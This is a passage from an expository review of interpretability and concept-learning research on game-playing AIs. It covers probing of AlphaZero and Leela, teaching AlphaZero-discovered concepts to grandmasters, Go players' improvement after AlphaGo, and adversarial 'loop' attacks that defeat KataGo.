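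Lomasov and colleagues' two simpler probes were especially exposed to this problem because they read the representation at only one of the 79 places in the network's input sequence, the one from which the network computes a move's probability. A third, more flexible probe read all 79 places and could have found information stored elsewhere or in a more complicated form. But its best accuracy on standard chess was 57% to 67%, well below that of the simpler probes. Since it performed poorly even where the concepts were readable, its failure in late layers is weak evidence that the information was missing.

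The labels may also be too crude. "Control of the centre" is a matter of degree, and a strong network might represent it with several finer features that predict the result of the game better than a single yes-or-no label. Each of these features could still be easy for a person to understand.

The early layers are equally hard to interpret. Lomasov and colleagues report no comparison with the raw input, an untrained network or random labels. An early layer is close to the raw board, so a probe could largely recognise open files or advanced pawns from the pieces' positions alone. Without McGrath and colleagues' baselines, 85% accuracy at layer 2 does not show that the network had formed the concept. The later decline in accuracy may therefore not be a loss of human-like understanding.

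The result is also limited evidence of convergence because the network's developers trained it to predict a chess engine's evaluations, whereas AlphaZero learned from self-play. The network's late layers are adapted to reproducing the engine's scores, so it is a weaker test of what a learner would discover from the game alone.

A study of Leela suggests that familiar terms can describe at least part of what its late layers do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer would have chosen. In one puzzle, early layers favoured greedy captures, middle layers favoured checks, and the final output was a knight sacrifice that forced mate. The last three layers added more than 1,100 points to the network's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, so late layers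 contribute much of its skill.

The late layers also introduced mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer had solved but the full network got wrong. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the full network usually played a quiet move instead. Using human concepts such as king safety and threats, the researchers found that late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they altered the representations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This shift, which improves play overall but sometimes ruins a good attack, can therefore be largely explained as caution.

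### Which concepts affect the moves?

The difference between representing a concept and using it is easier to study in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested an AlphaZero-style Hex program for nine concepts that people teach to new players. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces that can connect through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

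To test whether the program represented a concept, they fitted probes to 2,500 boards per concept. They compared each probe with one fitted to boards whose cells they had rearranged, which keeps the same information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. They also tested whether the program used each concept, by building 100 boards per concept on which it would lose unless it made the right reply. For example, if the opponent entered a bridge, the program had to complete the connection.

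By the end of training, the program could use all the concepts that help a player connect pieces. Its play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that a concept appears first in the search, and that the network then learns it by learning to predict the search's choices. A probe of the network alone could therefore miss a concept that the whole program already uses.

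The program did less well with dead cells, which are empty cells that cannot affect the result whoever fills them. Probes detected this concept less clearly, and the trained program still played useless moves in about a quarter of the tests. People value the concept because it helps them rule out moves, but training does not penalize a wasted move if the program would win or lose anyway. A network can therefore lack a human concept because training does little to reward learning it, without having an alien concept in its place.

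Lovering and colleagues did not show that the information their probes found caused the program's moves. To show that, researchers would need to change the representation and observe whether the move changes. The team also acknowledges that a program could pass all the tests of connecting patterns by following one general rule, which is to interrupt an opponent who is about to win.

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues trained replacement layers for Leela to separate features held in superposition. Each replacement layer imitates an original one using a few active features at a time, chosen from 16,384. The training used no human labels. The researchers then looked at where each feature was active, guessed what it represented, and for some features wrote a chess rule to check the guess.

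Some features matched their rules almost exactly. One was active on every square with an enemy knight and on no others. When another was active on a square, a pawn could capture an enemy piece there 97.0% of the time, and the feature was active on 86.6% of all such squares. Features for more complicated tactics matched their rules less closely. For one that seemed to represent a checkmate threat by the enemy queen, the corresponding figures were 67.0% and 10.0%, so the rule was at best a rough description.

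To find out which features affect moves, Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a distant bishop. The network almost always solves puzzles of this kind, but here it gave the winning move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than it gave a different capture.

Three features carried information about the bishop to the h7 square. Cutting off that information lowered the probability of checkmate to 23.4%. Reversing the features' contribution, a more drastic change than removing it, lowered the probability to 0.7%. Another feature marked squares that an enemy rook defended. When the researchers copied its activity onto h7, as if the rook protected the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%. Both kinds of intervention shifted the probability in the direction a chess player would expect.

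The network was less likely to play the checkmate because of one of White's own pawns, which had no part in the mate but made the network favour a more defensive move. Removing the feature that detected this pawn raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6%, nearly the same as removing the pawn itself. The features were familiar, but the network combined them in a way that a good player would call a mistake.

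The study gives stronger evidence than probing that human-usable concepts drive some of a strong network's moves, but it does not show how much of the network's play they explain. The detailed examples cover only a few positions, and the replacement layers miss up to 40% of the variation in the originals. Some features remain hard to interpret, and Lin and colleagues say the cause could be the network itself, errors in the replacement layers or their own limited understanding of the board. Nobody has yet measured how much the network's strength depends on those features.

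## Can people learn the chess concepts that only AlphaZero had?

McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that people had already labelled. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, instead used AlphaZero's choices to find concepts, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. Their study is the closest anyone has come to testing the usable-concepts reading, which predicts that people can learn a capable machine's unfamiliar concepts. A longer early version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives more detail about the puzzles and lessons.

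### Finding a concept without labels

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept as a direction in the network's representation space, called a concept vector. They wanted concepts that motivate plans, so they compared sequences of positions instead of single positions.

AlphaZero's search records the line it chose and the lines it rejected because it rated them clearly lower or spent less time on them. If AlphaZero chose a line because it has more of some concept, such as active pieces, then that line should score higher along some direction v than the rejected lines at every step.

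Let aₜ be the network's representation t moves into the chosen line, and bₜⱼ its representation t moves into a rejected line that branches off at move j. The researchers look for the vector v that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v · aₜ ≥ v · bₜⱼ for every t and j.

If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. As written, the problem has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality and makes the objective zero. In a working version, each inequality must hold by a small positive margin.

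Minimising the sum of absolute values keeps the vector sparse, as it did for McGrath and colleagues' probes. For example, suppose a representation has only three numbers. At every step, the first is higher by 2 on the chosen line, the second is higher by 1, and the third is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. If the required margin is 1, the vector with the smallest sum gives the first number a weight of 0.5 and the other two a weight of 0.

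Real representations are much larger. Layer 19, where the researchers did most of their work, has 16,384 numbers, while the lines they compared were only five or ten moves long. One position therefore gives at most a few dozen inequalities. Many vectors could satisfy them, and some of those vectors will reflect chance features of that position.

Schut and colleagues first tested the method on familiar concepts with human labels. At layer 19, the inequalities held on new positions 99% of the time for the presence of a given piece and 92% of the time for themes from a collection of strategy puzzles. For the terms in Stockfish's formula, they held 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random direction. Strengthening a strategic theme's vector inside the network could also make AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the direction affects its moves. This last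 check did not cover the new concepts.

### Filtering the candidates

The search for new concepts began with 3,974 positions from games AlphaZero had played against itself. In each position, the final network chose a different move than an earlier version rated 75 Elo points lower did. At that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% in a match, so AlphaZero had learned these choices late, when it was already very strong.

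The researchers then tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to another network. They collected further positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one, and called these prototypes. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that could play chess but agreed with the final network's first choice on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It trained on some of the prototypes by minimising

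Σ KL(teacher's move probabilities, student's move probabilities),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The researchers then counted how often student and teacher chose the same move on prototypes the student had not seen.

As a control, Schut and colleagues trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with the teacher's choices. It improved less than the student trained on prototypes. In the examples they present, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought that student to a level that self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps to reach.

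The student trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the student trained on random positions did. So prototypes may be good training material in general, perhaps because they are difficult, and some of the gain may have little to do with a particular concept.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates before any person had seen a puzzle, so the figure does not measure the share of AlphaZero's concepts that people cannot learn. Both versions of the study attribute the removals to the rule for choosing a student. Schut and colleagues expected many of their raw vectors to represent familiar concepts or to apply to a single position, and neither kind would count as an alien concept.

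The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They then measured the rank of each set of representations (the number of independent directions in which they vary). At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. At the start of the part of the network that chooses moves, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. Before any processing, they were 728 and 730, so the boards themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games.

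Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. The proxy is rough because a direction may contribute to the rank without AlphaZero using it, and one concept may involve several directions. Still, the comparison suggests that AlphaZero's games produce some patterns of activity that human games do not.

To score a single concept, the researchers took k basis directions from each set of games and used them to approximate the concept vector as closely as possible. The novelty score is

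(squared error using human games) − (squared error using AlphaZero's games).

For example, if a vector of length 1 has a squared error of 0.40 with the human directions and 0.35 with AlphaZero's, its score is 0.05. A concept passed if its score was positive, however small, for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 1.7% of the original vectors passed both filters.

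A positive score means that a concept fits the positions in AlphaZero's games better than those in grandmasters' games. This doesn't show that grandmasters lack the concept. They might understand it well but rarely use it because it is risky or takes too long to calculate during a game.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

One of the surviving concepts includes a puzzle with White to make the ninth move. The grandmaster who received it moved a bishop to e3, which follows the usual advice to bring out the pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead (9.Bg5). Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. Each side has made one extra move, and the position differs from the one after the grandmaster's move only in that Black's pawn is on h6.

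In one continuation, Black castles. White captures a knight on d4, Black recaptures with a pawn, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black's other knight then jumps to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on White's queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six.

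The detour to g5 makes the sacrifice work. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White has the better position, but White would be losing if the pawn were on h7.

The sacrifice is only one possibility and is not in AlphaZero's main line. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" and gave other reasons for it. A pawn on h6 weakens Black's plan of advancing the f-pawn and gives White's pawns something to attack. The grandmaster had missed the move but had no difficulty explaining it in ordinary chess terms.

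Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players have long used bishop moves to provoke pawn weaknesses. They suggest the novelty may lie in combining these moves with a queen sacrifice that brings a lasting advantage but no immediate gain. Whether AlphaZero had a new concept depends on whether an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas counts as one. If it does, the example is evidence against the strict claim that capable learners have only existing human concepts. Otherwise, AlphaZero is just better at combining known ideas.

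It's also unclear what the concept is. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to advance a pawn from in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that readers may not see exactly what the two puzzles have in common. To try to find out, they linked concepts that tend to occur in the same positions, and this one was linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. But their method linked 29% of all possible pairs of concepts, so a link is not very informative.

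A chess blogger offers a simpler explanation in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. People often know a concept and notice that it applies, but reject the move because they overlook something several moves later. On this view, the grandmaster missed 9.Bg5 because of weaker calculation, and AlphaZero's advantage came from search. The grandmaster readily understood the move, which fits this explanation well but also fits the view that the idea was new and easy to learn.

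### Teaching four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-authored McGrath and colleagues' study, so he was already familiar with AlphaZero. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts and worked on them at home in three phases.

In the first phase, players had two hours to solve four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives. In the third, they had two hours to solve four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

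An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player gave the wrong reason for the move in written comments. The table shows the scores.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 |
| All four | 13/52 (25%) | 24/51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. The player who studied the concept behind 9.Bg5 solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Both solutions were quiet bishop moves, like 9.Bg5. One forced a rook into a passive position, and the other discouraged a pawn advance.

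The numbers are small, and standard tests give conflicting results. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time by a two-sided sign test, which is not usually considered significant. Comparing 13 out of 52 with 24 out of 51 gives a p-value of about 0.02, but this treats every answer as independent, when many came from the same player and concerned the same concept.

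Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. The average is right, since 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error is too small to describe the variation between concepts. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight above zero, three at zero and two below. The changes vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one, three stayed level and two lost one. Even then, the standard error is about 0.32, and a t-test would give a p-value of about 0.02. Any other arrangement would make the result weaker.

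Players could also improve for reasons other than learning the concepts. No control group took both tests without the lesson, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the format. Schut and colleagues also raise the possibility of priming. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a player might realise that the natural move is usually wrong and look for something stranger. Schut and colleagues think top players are less susceptible to this because such players routinely look for unobvious ideas, but say the size of the effect is unclear.

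In the experiment with the student network, a control group trained on AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The human experiment had no such control, but one could be added. Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could also have tested every player on some concepts that only the others had studied. If scores rose as much on those, the players would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

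Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems fair. It gives some reason to think that very strong players can learn from AlphaZero's examples, but only weak evidence that they learned these 13 concepts in particular.

### What the lessons can reveal about alien concepts

The grandmasters' scores, high or low, can't be used to estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts are alien, because Schut and colleagues had selected the 13 concepts for being teachable. They tested this by teaching a network, not a person, and they note that the two may differ, but a concept too irregular to learn from examples would probably fail with both. They also searched only for concepts that a sparse, linear vector could represent, so they would have missed any concept spread over thousands of numbers or encoded in a more complicated form. Those concepts may be the hardest for people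 to learn.

The failures are equally hard to interpret. One concept involved playing for space while a pawn down. Before the lesson, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the concept's puzzles, but not all the ideas behind it. After the lesson, in a new position, the player rejected AlphaZero's move because a rook move seemed to let Black keep the extra pawn. AlphaZero treated the rook as misplaced and kept advancing. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player had not learned the concept, and suggest that it may be inherently difficult and need more examples.

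The lesson consisted of four puzzles per concept, with about five minutes for each. Players got no explanation in words and could not try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why they were wrong. That is too little instruction to show that a player can't learn a concept. Better lessons may now be possible, because *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that newer models can explain their actions in English. However, a clear explanation may not accurately describe how the model chose its move.

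Schut and colleagues think some concepts may be too hard for people. In one puzzle, AlphaZero keeps the queens on the board despite a possible attack on its king, because it has calculated a tactical defence. The grandmaster said that the threat would have been a serious worry and that the defence was hard to spot. A player could understand this plan completely but be unable to check that it is safe in a particular game. The player would have learned the concept in one sense but still couldn't use it, which complicates any definition of "human-usable" that requires people to apply a concept unaided.

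Some wrong answers did not reflect a lack of understanding. In the final phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played something else. The researchers call this overthinking and suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. In another puzzle, AlphaZero forced a draw by pushing a pawn. The grandmaster understood why but considered it the worst practical choice, since other moves also held the draw and gave the opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero had trained against itself, where it could not count on mistakes. The grandmaster's answer was scored as a failure to find the right move, although it reflected a different goal.

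A player may also find the right move without having learned the concept. For example, they may find a quiet bishop move by eliminating everything else, or from a general sense of what AlphaZero likes. Unseen puzzles and written comments partly guard against this. A stricter test would include positions where the concept seems to apply but fails, such as the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn still on h7. Someone who has the concept should be able to distinguish these from positions where it works, and explain the difference.

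### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from machines, with far more examples than the grandmasters saw. In March 2016, AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, surprised Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Similar programs became available to the public in 2017.

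In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They covered the first 60 moves of each game and used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the program's best move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

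Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence new to their records. Before superhuman programs, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's index of quality, but afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points. Novel moves had improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60.

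Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also got better. So did moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's recommended line.

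This is much stronger evidence of learning than the grandmaster study provides. It shows that players' judgment improved in positions they had never seen, but not which concepts, if any, were behind the improvement. The players may have acquired new concepts or learned to weigh old ones differently.

A natural experiment from South Korea supports the view that the programs were responsible, which the timing alone does not prove. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that Go players in the army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also cites a study in which younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

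Go players have also moved closer to the programs' choices. When researchers replayed 300 years of human games, the players' moves increasingly matched those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise from 2017. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that people have been copying and preserving machine solutions. This convergence is not independent, because Go players changed their play after watching the machine. It is evidence about whether people can learn such ideas, not about whether they would have found them alone.

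Go programs are still much stronger than the best human players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The programs can search far more positions than a person can, so we can't tell from ratings how much of the gap reflects concepts that players have yet to learn.

### Less change in elite chess

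AlphaZero's influence on human chess is harder to detect. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that it had influenced him and that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". Bilalić and colleagues looked for this influence in 11.6 million decisions made in games between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors. They measured each decision against Stockfish.

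Play improved fairly steadily over most of the period. The researchers expected a further jump when engines began using neural networks, but the best players showed no significant gain, and their accuracy declined slightly at the end of the period.

This is evidence against a large and rapid improvement, but not against players having adopted particular ideas. DeepMind released only ten of AlphaZero's games in 2017 and another 200 a year later, so players had only a few years to absorb them. The analysis left out the first ten moves of each game, where new opening ideas would appear. A player can also change style without becoming more accurate by Stockfish's standards.

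The difference from Go may also reflect players' earlier experience with superhuman programs. Chess engines overtook the best humans in the mid-2000s, so grandmasters had been training with stronger programs for over a decade when AlphaZero arrived. Go had no superhuman programs before AlphaGo.

### A machine strategy passed from person to person

The records of professional games and the grandmaster study both lack a control group of people randomly assigned to learn without a machine. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) had such a group in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, an experiment with 1,155 participants and a much simpler task.

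Participants chose ten moves through a network of linked nodes, gaining or losing points with each move. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid early losses, so the researchers expected few participants to find this strategy. A learning program found it in under five minutes of training.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations. The first generation consisted of eight people in half of the populations, and five people and three trained machines in the other half. From the second generation on, all participants were human. Each chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the candidates' scores but not which were machines. They watched and copied that player's moves, then tried the same networks themselves. Later they solved new networks alone, and their solutions served as examples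 for the next generation.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, people always learned it in the next generation, and in nine of the 15 populations they kept it through the last generation. In each later generation of these populations, 30% to 50% of participants also described the strategy in writing, so many could state the idea and not only copy the moves.

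Brinkmann and colleagues can attribute the difference to the machines because they used random assignment and included all-human populations for comparison. They show that a strategy can be very hard for people to discover but fairly easy to learn, as the usable-concepts reading requires. However, they designed the task to have such a strategy, and it can be stated in one sentence about accepting early losses. Even the researchers who found AlphaZero's concepts gave no such summary of them.

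Brinkmann and colleagues expect other machine discoveries to be beyond what people can learn or pass on. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but has not yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold. AlphaFold is a reasonable place to look for alien concepts, but a serious attempt to isolate one and teach it to scientists would give stronger evidence than their not having picked up its methods.

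## Why do superhuman Go programs fail at something amateurs understand?

The grandmaster lessons tested whether people can learn a machine's concepts. Go offers the reverse case, in which superhuman programs misjudge a pattern that amateurs easily understand. An image classifier makes a similar mistake when it relies on non-robust features, which predict well on ordinary inputs but mislead the classifier when an attacker exploits them.

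### Living groups and loops

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Players usually make a group alive by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but can't because the first stone placed in either eye would have no liberties. When two opposing groups without two eyes can each survive only by capturing the other, the one with more liberties usually wins.

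The attack on KataGo, the superhuman Go program, uses a race of this kind. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a closed loop of stones. The attacker then encircles the loop from outside and captures it, although KataGo has many chances to save it.

### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found this strategy by training a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first version won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained again, and the new attacker discovered the loops. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

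The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the hand-written rule. The attacker itself used 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than any person. More search helps, but it is not a practical defence because ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a good home computer. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the loop of stones.

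The attacker is otherwise a poor player. *Human games* reports that Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it convincingly. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's best human would rank among the top 250 professionals.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone advantage when he played KataGo in July 2026 (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). He lost the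 first game badly and won the next two (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing loops. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

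In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

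| Defended program | Attack | Defender's simulations | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
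| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids, so the program had the information it needed.

The defences made attacks harder, as the 4% shows, but worked best against attacks the program had already faced. The new loops differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to people and hardly affect how difficult the loops are to defend against. A player who understands why one loop is in danger can apply the same idea to the next, but the defended programs apparently learned something less general.

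*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, starting games from positions that already contained loops. The original attacker beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed network in 23.91%. Tseng and colleagues broke every other defence by retraining the attacker. Ju, Wu and colleagues did not retrain it, so their test was weaker.

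KataGo adopted transformers in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but does not mention loops. The 2024 vision transformer's results are a reason not to assume that switching to transformers has fixed the problem.

### A cheaper way to count

Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. A convolutional network can count a large group's liberties only by passing information from stone to stone, layer after layer. The easiest method is to add each stone's liberties to the running total arriving from one side and pass the sum to the other side.

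This works if the group has ends. In a line of five stones with one liberty each, the middle stone receives a total of 2 from each side and adds its own 1, giving the correct count of 5. But suppose 20 stones form a closed loop with four liberties in all, and one of the stones has no liberties of its own. After 20 steps, the total reaching that stone from each side has travelled all the way around the loop and equals 4, so the count is 8. After 40 steps it is 16. If the group inside has six liberties, the loop is losing the race by four to six, but the network's count makes it look safe.

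Wu's main evidence was that the misjudgement consistently went away when he edited positions to break the loop but keep the inner group surrounded. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, don't cause the error, probably because they are common and a few layers are enough to process the whole loop. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable loops occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training does little to reward a better method. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

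The vision transformer's losses are evidence against the part of this explanation that attributes the weakness to convolution. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. But Ju and colleagues trained their networks on a million human games, and their convolutional network had the weakness too. Large loops are rare in both kinds of training, so their rarity is the best-supported part of Wu's account.

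### Two readings of the flaw

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion called the flaw evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Liberties are a clear concept in a game with simple rules, so learners should converge on it. KataGo instead seemed to have learned a concept "arbitrarily close to, and yet distinct from" the real one. This is a problem for Wentworth's view that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, with no equally natural concepts very close to them.

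Wu replied that there are two simple concepts here. One is the number of different empty points that touch the group. The other is a running sum of the empty points next to each of its stones, with a correction for nearby points that would obviously count twice. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second needs less memory because the network does not have to record which points it has already counted. Which concept is simpler depends on the machine that computes it, so learners that all prefer simplicity may still learn different concepts.

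The theorem about natural latents offers little protection against such near misses because it measures average error. Suppose two yes-or-no judgements about whether a group will survive disagree in one position in a thousand. Knowing one leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other, so by this measure they are almost the same concept. But an attacker wins by steering every game into a position where they disagree.

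Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, that the attack reveals an error in a largely correct version of a human concept. People can explain the attack in terms of groups and captures, copy it and teach novices to stop it. KataGo might instead have lost to a series of unremarkable moves that it happened to answer badly, with no strategy that anyone could describe. Wu also tried such positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the loops.

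The shared failure is weaker evidence for this reading than it looks, because these programs have similar networks and training, and what they share is a mistake. It matters more that people can describe the attack. If Wu is right, KataGo's concept is a sum that counts some points twice, which is unfamiliar but which anyone can learn in a few minutes. However, a person can exploit a program's mistake if they know when it occurs, even if they don't know what the program computes.

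### Evidence from inside the network

If KataGo uses running totals, some part of its representation should match the true number of liberties for groups with ends but exceed it for loops. The excess should depend on the loop's size and on how many layers the information has passed through. Replacing the inflated number with the correct one should make KataGo defend the loop. If the network instead has essentially the human concept with a local fault, researchers should find a correct count, or a correct judgement that the group is in danger, that a later layer either doesn't use or overrides. They would also need to compare separately trained programs to see whether they share the same internal quantity or only the same failure.

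Nobody has published such a test. Wang and colleagues came closest by comparing KataGo's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which closed the loop in only one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels, or sets of numbers covering the whole board, differed strongly. Training KataGo on loop positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests which channels to study but doesn't show what they compute, and they could be responding to a mistake made elsewhere. A researcher in the LessWrong discussion said that one group had studied a problem related to counting liberties but had made little progress.

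The evidence is more direct for a different pattern, the ladder. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture some stones, and the other keeps extending them in a zigzag across the board. The stones escape if they reach a friendly stone in time. Ju and colleagues fitted a probe to their two networks to predict whether the stones would escape. On a set with equal numbers of escapes and captures, it was right 59.15% of the time for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the mixed one. Uncertain predictions counted as wrong, so the lower score may not mean that the network had almost no information about ladders. Still, people find ladders fairly simple, and KataGo's developers include information about them in the network's input instead of relying on it to learn them.

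### Strong play and exact structure

Go is too complex for anyone to calculate perfect play, so nobody can check how often KataGo is wrong in general. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used two games in which a solver can identify the best moves, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses.

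In Chomp, an exact rule determines which player can win. Each position has a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, not assigned to any position reachable in one move. When only the poisoned square is left, the number is 0. When one more square is left beside it, the player to move can reach that 0 position, so the number is 1. A player facing 0 loses against perfect play, and every winning move leaves the opponent at 0.

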